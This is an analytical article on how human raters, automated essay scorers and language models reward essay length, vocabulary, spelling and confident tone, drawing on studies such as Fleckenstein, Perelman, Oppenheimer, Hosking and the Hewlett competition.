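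The raters in this experiment were 84 trainee teachers who had never scored texts of this kind. Each scored nine essays, one from each combination, using the same guide as the experts. On average they gave longer essays lower scores, so they did not simply prefer longer essays.

| Expert score | Trainees' average for short essays | For medium essays | For long essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
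| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |
| All | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 |

The trainees broadly followed the experts' ranking, giving average scores of 1.81, 3.01 and 3.77 to essays that the experts had scored 2, 3 and 4. But they gave short essays 0.41 points more than long ones. The difference was 0.84 points among the weakest essays and 0.19 at each of the other two levels.

Perhaps the trainees undervalued length. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that many teachers of English as a foreign language think of writing mainly as avoiding mistakes and expect longer texts to contain more of them. The trainees may also not have realized how hard it is to write a long essay in 30 minutes, since essay exams in German schools usually last closer to 90.

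But the trainees may have treated length fairly if the expert scores already contained a bonus for it. Suppose the experts add half a point to a long essay because it is long. A long essay with an expert score of 3 then deserves only 2.5, while a short essay with the same score deserves 3. A trainee who judged quality perfectly and ignored length would score the short essay half a point higher. Compared with the expert scores, this trainee would appear biased against long essays.

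A fairly small bonus for length would be enough to explain the trainees' average gap of 0.41. In the first study, scores rose by about 0.3 points for every 82 words among equally proficient pupils. If that whole rise were undeserved, a difference of about 110 words between the short and long essays would produce the gap. This is plausible, since every long essay was at least 58 words longer than every short one.

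However, the trainees' gap was more than four times as large for the weakest essays, whereas a constant bonus would produce the same gap at every level of quality. The trainees may have been especially hard on long texts full of errors, or the experts may have given length the most credit when an essay had few other strengths.

The data fit both explanations because the experiment compares the trainees only with the experts. The two groups responded differently to length, but deciding which group was closer to the truth would require a measure of essay quality independent of both.

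To measure quality as precisely as possible, the researchers used only the 1,333 essays, out of 2,389, to which both experts had given the same score. This reduces errors particular to one expert, but it doesn't reduce any credit that both experts gave for length.

Fleckenstein and colleagues considered it implausible that beginners would be less biased than highly trained experts, and concluded that the experts' preference for longer essays was at least partly appropriate. They assumed that training makes raters' scores more valid as well as more consistent, but their experiment didn't test this.

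### Whether length is a fair criterion

People who defend length as a criterion usually argue that it reflects two things a timed essay should measure, a developed argument and fluent writing. Developing an argument takes space for examples and replies to objections. Fluency matters particularly in a foreign language, because a writer who has to search for words has less attention left for ideas. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a study of primary-school writing in which length correlated at 0.62 with scores for content but at only 0.09 with scores for grammar and spelling. If those raters had simply liked long texts, length would probably have raised both scores. Such a preference could explain the TOEFL scores that Lee and colleagues studied, where even scores for mechanics correlated with length at 0.60 and 0.67. But learners who write more English may also make fewer mistakes in it.

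The SAT results also give the defenders some support. The essay counted towards a total writing score that came mostly from multiple-choice questions. If raters had given length too much credit as a sign of the skills those questions tested, then among essays with the same score, the longer ones would tend to come from students with weaker multiple-choice results. The correlations that Kobrin and colleagues published imply hardly any such tendency, since word count and total writing score correlate at about −0.06 when the essay score is held fixed. By this standard, the raters gave length roughly the right amount of credit, although multiple-choice questions are a poor test of whether a student can develop an argument.

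Critics reply that length matters so much only because the task is artificial. Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* compares College Board studies with other data, including tests he ran himself. Length explained 40% to 60% of the variance in scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. He also cites a study of untimed psychology essays, with a limit of 1,250 words, in which length explained only 1.7%. He argues that when students must write immediately about a topic they have hardly considered, their essays differ mainly in length.

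Perelman's comparison combines different tests, students and topics, so time may not be the only cause of the decline in the correlation. Word limits also make essays more similar in length, which lowers the correlation whatever raters think of long essays. And someone who defends length as a sign of fluency can accept his figures, because fluency should matter less when everyone has time to finish. The disagreement is partly about whether speed is part of good writing. A university might reasonably want to know how quickly applicants can set out an argument in an examination. But a score that depends on speed will mislead it if it wants to know how well they write coursework, which they can plan and revise.

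Whether length deserves credit also depends on the kind of text. Fleckenstein and colleagues point out that an argumentative essay needs room for its points, while readers generally expect an email to be brief. Raters who learned to reward length in essays could therefore score essays fairly but emails unfairly.

Length also becomes a worse sign of quality if students pad their essays to gain marks. Some students who took the SAT in May 2005 had just heard about Perelman's finding, and one told Salon (2005) that they "all tried to write as much as possible". Writers can lengthen an essay with shell language, stock sentences that introduce and connect arguments but would suit almost any topic. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) studied shell language as a way test-takers might try to raise their scores without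 writing better.

To defend length as a criterion, a testing organisation would have to show that longer essays earn higher scores because of what the extra words contribute, and that padding doesn't earn marks. Critics would have to show that raters reward words that add nothing or give useful words too much credit. A correlation between length and score can't establish any of this. Kobrin and colleagues proposed a more direct test, in which raters would score essays on the same topic, with the same examples, that differed only in length.

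Even that experiment would require its designers to decide what counts as quality, because adding 200 words to an essay always changes more than its length. A fuller explanation of an example might improve the essay, in which case a higher score would be fair. Repetition would probably make it worse, so raters who gave both versions the same score would already be giving too much credit for length.

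### Training and experience

Fleckenstein and colleagues mention a proposal to train raters on essays that vary in length at every score level, so that they learn not to rely on length. The samples that Perelman examined in 2005 seem to have had the opposite effect. They included essays that the College Board used to train its raters, and if higher-scoring samples were almost always longer, new raters could easily have learned to treat length as part of the standard.

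Experience doesn't seem to weaken the link between essay length and scores. Attali (2016), in *A Comparison of Newly-Trained and Experienced Raters on a Standardized Writing Assessment*, compared 16 raters who had each scored thousands of essays with 14 newcomers recruited online. The newcomers trained by scoring 20 essays and seeing the correct score after each one, and Attali kept only those whose scores came close enough. On the same 100 essays, the experienced raters' scores correlated more strongly with length than the newcomers' did. Fleckenstein and colleagues report that Barkaoui (2010) found the same with essays by learners of English, and they describe the difference in both studies as slight.

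Experienced raters' scores might correlate more strongly with length because they contain less noise, even if these raters give length no more weight than newcomers do. In that case, their scores should also correlate more strongly with other measures of the writers' ability. Attali compared the two groups on two such measures, the writers' scores on a second essay and their results on a test of reading and verbal reasoning. He found no significant difference between the groups' correlations with either measure, although with so few raters he could have missed a small one.

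The experienced raters' scores correlated more strongly with what Attali called the true scores of the essays, with a median correlation of 0.88 compared with 0.77 for the newcomers. But he calculated the true scores by averaging the experienced raters' own scores, which he acknowledged gave them an advantage.

Large scoring operations also measure accuracy against experts. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* covers 1,329 raters who scored short answers in American school tests, and it measures accuracy by how close each rater came to scores that experts had set in advance. Raters with more experience or education were no more accurate. Raters who had done better in the qualifying test were more accurate, but that test also compared their scores with the experts', so any undeserved bonus for length in the experts' scores would affect both measures.

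## Vocabulary, fluency and confident tone in human ratings

Besides length, raters notice spelling, long words, technical terms and a confident tone. Most of the evidence about these cues comes from experiments in which researchers change a text's style, try to keep its substance the same, and compare the ratings. These experiments can show that a cue affects ratings, but the cue increases agreement between raters only if it varies from one text to the next and most raters respond to it in the same direction.

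### Why raters who never confer respond to the same cues

Raters can notice style faster than they can check content. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid online workers to check pairs of answers written by language models for up to ten kinds of error, and told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The workers earned £0.60 per pair and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker must have spent less than three minutes on each pair. That is enough time to notice a grammatical slip, but hardly enough to verify the facts in both answers.

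The workers agreed most about what was easiest to see. Their agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, measured by Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected statistic that stays high when one verdict is much more common than the other. Hosking and colleagues describe the whole range as good, but two workers who each flagged 15% of answers at random would have a slightly higher AC1 than 0.64, at 0.66, and a kappa of zero.

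When quality is hard to judge, people may rely on how easy a text was to read, which psychologists call processing fluency. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, cites experiments in which fluency led people to judge statements as truer and to like things more. He relates this to attribute substitution, Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick's term for answering an easier question in place of a hard one. For example, a reader who can't tell whether an applicant is suited to graduate study may instead judge how easy the application was to read. Most readers struggle with the same obscure words, so fluency can push their scores in the same direction even if they never confer.

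Raters have also learned similar conventions at school. Teachers correct spelling, and students form ideas about what impresses a marker. When Oppenheimer polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Some of them will later mark other people's essays. But conventions can conflict, since the best-known style manuals recommend short, common words.

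### Spelling and the halo effect

The halo effect occurs when one impression of a person or piece of work affects judgements of its other qualities. Fleckenstein and colleagues describe a study in which punctuation, grammar and spelling errors affected trainee teachers' grades, even though the researchers had told them to grade only content. In a more recent study, good essays with more errors received lower scores even on content-only criteria. Other researchers found that vocabulary and spelling influenced teachers' marks for separate criteria, such as grammar, in essays by learners of English. These studies show that surface cues affect marks, but their results don't measure agreement between markers.

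Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect in their check for inattentive workers. They sometimes showed workers an answer that a model had written for a different request. Workers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Neither kind of error depends on the request, and the instructions had explained that an irrelevant answer could still be factually correct. The workers apparently decided that the answer was bad and then found other faults in it.

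A halo effect can raise or lower agreement between markers, depending on whether they react to the same feature in the same way. If one marker is charmed by an essay's opening joke and another is irritated by it, each reaction spreads through that marker's scores and the two agree less. Almost every marker notices misspelt words and dislikes them, so markers' scores for content, organisation and argument will agree partly because of spelling. An examination board might treat agreement on all three criteria as three separate pieces of evidence, even though much of it came from the same misspellings.

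### Technical language and a distinguished speaker

Technical terms can make an explanation seem better without adding to it. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues asked people to rate good and bad explanations of psychological findings. The good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while the bad ones only restated it. Some versions of each also mentioned the brain in a way that explained nothing, for example by attributing an error of judgement to "frontal lobe brain circuitry".

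Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, describe an earlier experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students. It didn't do so among 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when they contained it. In Väth and colleagues' own online version, 430 participants rated explanations of 18 findings from −3 to 3. Neuroscience again raised the ratings given by less expert participants, and the benefit shrank as expertise increased. They estimate that this benefit disappears somewhere between a science degree and a doctorate in neuroscience, and that above that level the same information lowers ratings.

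The direction of the effect could also vary with the explanation. Väth's group had used one of the 18 findings in a classroom exercise for years, collecting ratings from 887 students on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience to the good explanation lowered its average rating from 0.83 to 0.28. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments that Väth and colleagues cite found a mild positive effect on laypeople. They also cite several studies in which the extra length of the neuroscience versions did not account for the effect. Length may appeal to people in its own right, since *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research in which people preferred longer explanations.

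Technical language changed average ratings in these experiments, but the results give little reason to think that it makes raters agree closely. In the online study, individual ratings of both good and bad explanations covered almost the whole scale. The average gap between good and bad explanations was only 0.69 points, and some experts gave two or three points to explanations that explained nothing.

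A speaker's manner can also impress an audience. In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". Significance, a statistics magazine, recounts that they introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. His lecture mixed double talk, contradictions and irrelevant jokes, and he gave it to three audiences totalling 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers. According to Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect* (1977), the researchers hypothesised that an impressive enough lecture could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned, even if its content was meaningless. More than 90% of the audience said the lecture had stimulated their thinking, but David Walker points out that nobody asked them whether they had understood it.

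If 90% of an audience answer "yes", two randomly chosen members will give the same answer 82% of the time, which is the agreement expected by chance. Ratings of a single lecture can't show whether an audience can tell a good lecture from a bad one. The study also had no comparison group that heard the same nonsense from a dull speaker, so it doesn't show how much the actor's manner affected the ratings.

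*The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014) describes a replication with the original video that changed the interpretation of the ratings. Students in every sample again rated the lecture highly, but when the researchers asked directly about learning, the students didn't believe they had learned anything. They may therefore have been accurately rating their enjoyment, in which case the ratings are misleading only if a university treats them as measures of learning.

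In another experiment, whose summary Discover magazine quotes, 207 students watched lectures that varied separately in expressiveness and in how much material they covered, then rated them and took a 26-item test. Expressive lectures earned higher ratings, but students who watched them also did better on the test, so expressiveness was relevant to teaching. More content raised the ratings of dull lectures but made no detectable difference to the ratings of expressive ones.

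Lively delivery seems to have reduced the weight students gave to content. The simple essay model doesn't allow for this, because it keeps a rater's weight on quality fixed however strong the cue is. Alternatively, ratings of the lively lectures may already have been so high that more content could hardly raise them. If students did give content less weight, removing the effect of delivery from the scores afterwards wouldn't recover their opinion of the content, because they had barely taken it into account.

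### When long words count against the writer

Oppenheimer tested whether the strategy most of the Stanford undergraduates admitted to works. In his first experiment, he took excerpts from applications to graduate school and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. Students then decided whether to admit the applicant and said how confident they were. In the other experiments, students rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7.

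| Students | What made one version harder to read | Rating of easier version | Rating of harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | Longest synonyms in admission essays | 0.67 (scale −7 to 7) | −2.1 |
| 39 | A more complex translation of Descartes, without his name | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| 85 | Original long words in a sociology abstract, compared with shorter synonyms | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| 51 | An italic display font | 4.50 | 4.04 |
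| 27 | A printer low on toner | 4.0 | 5.0 |

A thesaurus can choose slightly wrong words, so the admission essays might have become worse as well as harder to read. The sociology abstract helps rule this out, because there mechanical replacement simplified the text and made the author seem more intelligent. The font experiment changed only how easy the text was to read. In the last experiment, the text was hard to read because the print was faint, which obviously had nothing to do with the author, and Oppenheimer suggests that students overcorrected for it.

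The first four results are individually weak. Oppenheimer reports each as significant at the 5% level, but two-sided p-values calculated from his published statistics are about 0.09, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.10. The results are more persuasive together because all four effects are in the same direction.

Oppenheimer's experiments also don't show that a wide vocabulary is a bad sign. He cites a study in which students who used more long words in their assignments had higher SAT scores and exam grades. A long word may be the most precise choice, and a student who knows it may know other things too. His experiments mostly concern long words used needlessly. He adds that Stanford students could probably understand the difficult versions, and that specialists might find jargon easy to read and distrust an author who avoided it.

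Each student rated only one version of a text, so the experiments show that a cue changed ratings but not whether it made raters agree more about which texts were better.

### Confident tone in AI answers

Developers often train language models using people's ratings of their output, and these raters face much the same difficulty as essay markers. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer in particular styles, such as cautiously or authoritatively. Workers who did not know about the instructions checked the 1,500 answers for errors, and the researchers more carefully checked a sample of 300.

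| Style the model was told to use | Answers with factual errors, according to workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Short, simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Long, technical words | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The workers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but fewer than a tenth as many in authoritative ones. These figures exclude answers in which the model refused the request. Complex vocabulary had no clear effect on how many factual errors the workers reported, so this experiment provides no evidence that long words made claims seem truer.

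The researchers' own error rates are less certain. Divided evenly, their sample contains about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to about two answers, too few to conclude that the authoritative answers contained more errors than the ordinary ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their judgements were not strictly unbiased. But sampling error could hardly explain why the workers' error rate for authoritative answers was so far below the researchers'.

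This experiment comes closer than the others to showing agreement on a wrong verdict. The workers' figures are majority verdicts, so in about a fifth of the authoritative answers the researchers saw a factual error that most of the workers had not reported. If the researchers were right, most of the workers made the same mistake about those answers without conferring. But the published figures don't show whether workers agreed more about authoritative answers than about cautious ones. The agreement of 0.64 on factual errors comes from the first experiment, which didn't vary tone.

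One group of workers rated how assertive the answers were, another rated their overall quality, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.68. This doesn't prove that tone caused the higher quality ratings, because good answers may naturally sound more confident. Quality scores followed specific errors more closely when workers had first looked for those errors than when they judged quality alone.

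Hosking and colleagues studied models from 2023, and the answers people rate now are usually more fluent and more often correct. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written justification helps people judge its answers. Nineteen undergraduates assessed answers to competition mathematics problems, and saw the justification for half of the answers. They were right 83.6% of the time without it and 80.9% with it. Each figure is based on 152 judgements, so the difference is four judgements and could easily be chance. At most, the result suggests that the justifications gave these students little help. Zhu and colleagues also cite research from 2025 in which explanations increased people's confidence in wrong answers without adding useful information.

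Training a model on human preferences may make its errors harder for raters to notice. Zhu and colleagues followed one model, Tulu 3.1, through its training, using other language models as raters. They examined wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that the raters had accepted when shown no justification. When the raters also saw a justification, they recognised 71.7% of these answers as wrong before the model's preference training and 60.2% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made the justifications more fluent and so hid signs of error. This is plausible, but the comparison didn't isolate fluency or test whether people would miss the same errors.

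### How much agreement a style cue can add

A rough calculation connects these shifts in average ratings with agreement. Suppose half the essays in a pile contain needlessly long words, and that these words change every rater's score by d standard deviations. Suppose also that the raters' scores would otherwise be unrelated. The long words alone would then produce a correlation of:

agreement = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4)

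The 4 appears because a feature that half the essays have, coded as 0 or 1, has a variance of one quarter.

| Effect of the cue on scores, in standard deviations | Agreement from the cue alone |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 |

Oppenheimer's sociology and font experiments had effects of 0.44 and 0.48 standard deviations, which correspond to agreement of only about 0.05. Length may have been connected with about 0.30 of the agreement between the ETS raters in Fleckenstein and colleagues' first study. A single style cue with an effect the size of Oppenheimer's couldn't explain why trained raters agree at 0.6 or 0.7. Several cues together could contribute more, especially since a student who spells well is also likely to have a wide vocabulary and write fluent sentences.

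Because the formula squares d, long words that irritate every marker raise agreement as much as long words that impress every marker.

The result is different if raters respond in opposite directions. If irrelevant neuroscience raised the scores given by half a panel by 0.5 standard deviations and lowered those given by the other half by the same amount, it would add 0.06 to the agreement between two members of the same half and subtract 0.06 from the agreement between members of different halves. In a large panel, these effects would nearly cancel out. The average effect on ratings would be zero, the same as if every member had ignored the neuroscience.

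To find out whether its raters share a cue, an organisation therefore needs each rater to score enough texts in both styles to estimate that rater's response separately. An experiment with other raters, or an average effect among the organisation's own raters, isn't enough. Few of the experiments on style collected such data, since many showed each person only one text or a handful.

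## Automated essay scorers and their agreement with human marks

Developers have built most automated essay scorers to reproduce human raters' marks, and they usually cite agreement with those marks as evidence that the programs work. If the raters gave credit for length, the program probably will too, and this will raise its agreement with them. Large language models can now mark essays without training on human marks, but people still judge them mainly by their agreement with human raters.

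### From human marks to weights

Ellis Page created the first such program, Project Essay Grade, in 1966. It couldn't assess qualities such as diction or fluency directly, so it counted features that tend to accompany them. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, explain the terms that Page and a colleague later used for this distinction. The qualities themselves are "trins", short for intrinsic variables, and the measurable stand-ins are "proxes", short for approximations. Page's original program had about 30 proxes, including average sentence length and the number of paragraphs, according to Bennett and Ben-Simon (2005), in *Toward Theoretically Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*. Most later programs follow the same routine:

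1. Human raters mark a training sample of up to several hundred essays, usually on a single topic.
2. The program counts the proxes in each essay.
3. A regression finds the weights with which the proxes best predict the human marks.
4. The developers apply these weights to a second sample of marked essays and report how closely the program's marks match the raters'.
5. The program marks new essays by counting their proxes and applying the weights.

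Human marks serve both to set the weights and to test them, and no step requires a separate measure of quality.

The simple essay model shows how a scoring program learns to give credit for length. Suppose the length-led raters, who give quality a weight of 0.3 and length a weight of 0.8, mark a training sample in which quality and length are unrelated. The program can count words exactly, but its only prox for quality correlates with quality at 0.5. The regression gives length a weight of 0.8, as the raters did, but gives the prox only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 because the prox measures quality poorly. The program therefore reproduces all of the raters' credit for length but loses most of their response to quality.

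The regression can also give weight to length when raters ignore it. Suppose quality and length correlate at 0.5 in the essays that the quality-led raters mark. Length then helps predict the part of quality that the prox misses, so the regression gives length and the prox equal weights of 0.28.

| | Length-led raters, length unrelated to quality | Quality-led raters, length correlated with quality at 0.5 |
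|---|---|---|
| Raters' weight on length | 0.80 | 0 |
| Program's weight on length | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Program's weight on its quality prox | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Agreement between two raters | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Agreement between the program and a rater | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Validity of the program's marks | 0.09 | 0.63 |

A developer who compared the two programs by their agreement with human raters would prefer the one whose marks have almost nothing to do with quality. That program agrees with each rater better than the raters agree with each other. The other program is fairly valid, but it would become less valid if students began to pad their essays.

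### Word count as a baseline

Studies typically find that automated scorers agree with human raters about as closely as the raters agree with each other, and this is the evidence developers most often give for their programs. Attali and Burstein, who worked for ETS, the maker of the scoring program e-rater, warned against relying on it. They pointed out that a program that considers only essay length can do almost as well, though it is clearly not a valid measure of writing. Near-human agreement therefore can't establish that a more complicated program is valid.

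In *Beyond Essay Length*, a study of TOEFL essays, Chodorow and Burstein (2004) found that the 1999 version of e-rater explained little of the variance in human scores beyond what essay length already predicted. A later version, e-rater01, did significantly better. Any useful test of a scorer should compare it with length alone, because the program's other features may contribute very little to a high correlation with human marks.

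A program can in principle agree with a rater more closely than another rater does, although Attali and Burstein also argue that it can't, and that developers therefore can't answer the objection by raising agreement further. A program that always gives the same essay the same mark adds no random error of its own, so the limit on its correlation with a rater is the square root of the correlation between raters, the same ceiling that applies to validity. If two raters correlate at 0.65, a program could correlate with each of them at up to √0.65, or about 0.81.

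Some programs have agreed with human raters more closely than the raters agreed with each other, which was supposed to be the limit. Bennett and Ben-Simon list a study of Project Essay Grade on an American teacher-licensing test in which pairs of raters correlated at 0.65 on average, while the program correlated with individual raters at 0.74. For e-rater on a test of written English, the figures were 0.69 between raters and 0.75 between the program and a rater. In other studies they list, the program agreed with a rater slightly less than a second human did.

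A program that agrees with a human rater more closely than a second human does may simply be less noisy. In the essay model, a program that only counted words would correlate with each length-led rater at 0.80, while the raters correlate with each other at only 0.73.

### Features designed not to measure length

The version of e-rater that Attali and Burstein introduced in 2006 uses ten features, which they designed to be relatively independent of essay length. Four are the numbers of errors in grammar, usage, mechanics and style, each divided by the number of words. Others measure the rarity and average length of words, and how closely the vocabulary resembles that of earlier essays at each score level.

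The effect of length is hard to remove completely, however. Many essays contain no errors of a given type, so the program adds one to every error count before dividing by the number of words. A faultless essay of 100 words then has an error rate of 1 in 100, while one of 400 words has a rate of 1 in 400. Attali and Burstein acknowledge that the shorter essay gets the higher rate.

The features for organisation and development remain more closely related to length. The organisation feature compares an essay with a model that has an introduction, three main points with a supporting idea for each, and a conclusion. Missing parts lower the score, but extra main points don't raise it. The development feature depends on the average length of the parts. Multiplying the number of parts by their average length gives roughly the length of the essay. An essay with all eight parts, averaging 40 words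 each, has 320 words, while one with four parts averaging 25 words has 100. A program that rewards both features therefore tends to reward longer essays, even if it doesn't use the total word count. These two features generally had the largest weights in Attali and Burstein's models.

Such a program may still be better than a word counter, since it gives credit when a student adds a missing conclusion but not when a student adds a fourth main point. But separating length into structure and development doesn't show that either measure captures what a reader would value in an essay's structure or development.

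### A near-perfect true-score correlation

Attali and Burstein looked for stronger evidence by comparing marks across different essays. They found almost 2,000 American pupils in grades 6 to 12 who had each written on two topics. The program's marks for the two essays correlated at 0.59, about the same as the average marks of two human raters, at 0.58. Attali and Burstein then correlated the program's mark for one essay with the human mark for the other, and corrected the result for the unreliability of both:

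true-score correlation = correlation across essays / √(program's reliability × raters' reliability)

After correction for unreliability, the correlation between the program's scores and the raters' was 0.97. The reliabilities imply an uncorrected correlation of about 0.57, so the program's and raters' own inconsistency could explain almost all their disagreement across essays.

This design is better than comparing marks for a single essay because a peculiarity of one essay, such as an unusually long anecdote, can't raise the correlation unless the pupil repeats it in the other. Attali and Burstein concluded that the program and the raters measure a very similar construct, and the evidence supports this conclusion for these pupils.

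Even if e-rater and human raters measure the same construct, that construct may not be quality, because true scores include any credit that raters consistently give for length. A pupil who writes at length on one topic may well do so on another. If length is a stable habit unrelated to quality, and human true scores combine the two in the same proportions as the length-led raters' scores, a perfectly reliable word counter would have a true-score correlation with the raters of 0.8/√0.73, or 0.94, and a validity of zero. Attali and Burstein give no true-score correlation for word count alone, so it's unclear how far e-rater's 0.97 exceeds it. They mention an earlier study in which a multiple-choice test of English had a true-score correlation of 0.90 with writing tasks, although the test required no composition.

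### How much length should count

If human marks may include undeserved credit for length, experts could set the weights instead. Bennett and Ben-Simon tried this with a slightly earlier configuration of e-rater, which had twelve features, including total word count. Two committees of five writing experts decided how much each feature should count towards the marks of American eighth-grade pupils. Before making its final decision, one committee saw the weights the program already used, while the other did not.

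| Feature group, first essay task | Final weight, committee shown the program's weights | Final weight, committee not shown them | Program's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style | 25% | 23% | 43% |
| Organisation and development | 24% | 29% | 14% |
| Vocabulary specific to the topic | 19% | 40% | 6% |
| Word complexity | 13% | 6% | 8% |
| Essay length | 19% | 2% | 30% |

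The experts wanted length to count for less than it did in the program, but the program's weights seem to have influenced them. The committee that saw those weights raised its own weight for length from 11% to 19% after learning that the program's was 30%. Individual members' final weights for length ranged from 10% to 40%.

These figures don't show that e-rater rewarded length more than human raters did. The program's 30% was a common default, which the developers had set by judgement to keep length from dominating the scores. The experts were stating how much length should count, and an expert who would give it 2% in principle might give it much more weight when marking essays.

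Bennett and Ben-Simon also built a scorer from each committee's weights. The scorer that used the uninformed committee's weights correlated less with human scores than the version with mostly statistical weights, and it matched them exactly much less often. If the human raters had given too much credit for length, a scorer that gave it less would agree with them less even if it was better, and a developer who insisted on agreement would reject it.

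But this scorer may also have been worse. It gave 40% of the weight to topic-specific vocabulary, and Attali and Burstein later found that e-rater's measures of such vocabulary were very unreliable from one essay to the next. The experts may have wanted to reward relevant content but instead given a large weight to a noisy word count. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite research on Criterion, an ETS system that uses e-rater, in which content accounted for only 1% to 6% of the variance in scores. The statistical weights may therefore have favoured grammar and length partly because the program could measure them better.

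### The Hewlett competition

The best-known claim that programs mark as well as people comes from a competition that the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation sponsored in 2012. Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner compared scoring programs from nine testing companies on pupils' work from six American states. The collection had 22,029 pieces of writing, with 4,343 in the test sets. Shermis and Hamner concluded that automated scoring could produce scores similar to human ones, and a press release described the accuracy of the two as virtually identical.

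Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, argues that the data don't support this, partly because the study judged humans and programs by different standards. It compared human raters with each other but compared programs with a "resolved" score that combined or selected from the human marks. In four of the eight sets, the resolved score was the higher of the two marks.

Perelman illustrates the problem with an essay whose true score is 3.4. Two raters who must give whole numbers might mark it 3 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 3, or 4 and 4. If these outcomes are equally likely, the raters agree half the time. The resolved score is the higher mark, which is 4 in three of the four cases, so a program that always gives this essay a 4 matches the resolved score 75% of the time. The program appears more reliable than the raters only because matching the resolved score is easier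 than matching another rater.

One reason to use resolved scores is that pupils receive them as their results, so a testing company may want to predict them. Comparing a human rater with a resolved score would also have been unfair, because the score would already include that rater's mark. A more even comparison would test both the program and one rater against another rater's marks. Attali and Burstein did this in their main analysis by building the models on one set of human marks and testing them on the other.

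Even the fairer comparison wouldn't answer Perelman's more basic objection, that the study never defined the writing quality it was supposed to measure. In half the sets, raters scored pupils on their understanding of a text or its content, not on how well they wrote. One question asked about the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building. The scoring notes listed acceptable points, including flammable gases and violent air currents, and Perelman was fairly confident he could write a program to score the answers by counting key words. Such a program might give useful evidence about whether a pupil understood the passage, but high agreement with raters on this task is no evidence that it can mark writing.

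Answer length matters too. In five of the eight sets, answers averaged between about 99 and 173 words. The study also removed all paragraph breaks, so paragraphing could not be used to judge structure or development in the longer essays.

### When language models agree with each other

A feature-based scorer takes its weights from human marks, so it could acquire the raters' habits. A general-purpose language model that a university prompts to mark an essay acquires its habits in other ways. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the English qualifications regulator Ofqual, notes that such a model can't inherit bias from marks it was never trained on. It may still have bias from its other training data. Several models could therefore rely on the same cue even if the human raters don't use it.

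*AI in University Assessment*, from OPRAISE, a research project involving several British universities, provides evidence of this. The project collected 761 undergraduate psychology essays that examiners at three universities had already marked. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same essays. The researchers tested 27 combinations of instructions for each model and used the one that worked best on a fifth of the essays.

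Every pair of models agreed at a QWK above 0.74. When each model marked 100 essays again over five days, Gemini gave an identical mark 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The models agreed much less with the examiners, even after the researchers averaged the three models' marks.

| University | Essays | QWK, models and examiners | Rank correlation | Same degree class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
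| Cambridge | 133 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 63% |
| Nottingham | 172 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 53% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 35% |

These results would have reassured a university that checked only whether the models agreed with each other. Noise in the examiners' marks could account for some of the gap between the models' agreement with each other and their agreement with the examiners. If the models and examiners valued the same things and differed only through independent noise, their correlation would be the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the models correlate at 0.74, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.90. To produce the rank correlations in the table, two examiners' marks would then have to correlate at about 0.47 at Cambridge, 0.28 at Nottingham and 0.14 at Manchester Metropolitan.

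The Cambridge figure is believable for long essays, and according to OPRAISE, the models agreed with examiners there about as closely as two humans would be expected to agree. At Manchester Metropolitan, noise could be the whole explanation only if examiners hardly agreed with each other. Another possible explanation is that some modules had stricter examiners than others. The essays came from 87 different assignments, and the models had no information about which examiners were strict, so differences in strictness would lower agreement even if the models and examiners rewarded the same qualities.

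OPRAISE also measured the essays' length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and cohesion. All four had small but statistically significant relationships with the models' marks and mostly negligible ones with the examiners' marks. Range of vocabulary best predicted the models' average mark, mainly because of Gemini and Claude. The low correlation between length and the examiners' marks is similar to the one Perelman cited for untimed psychology essays, and differs sharply from the results for timed tests.

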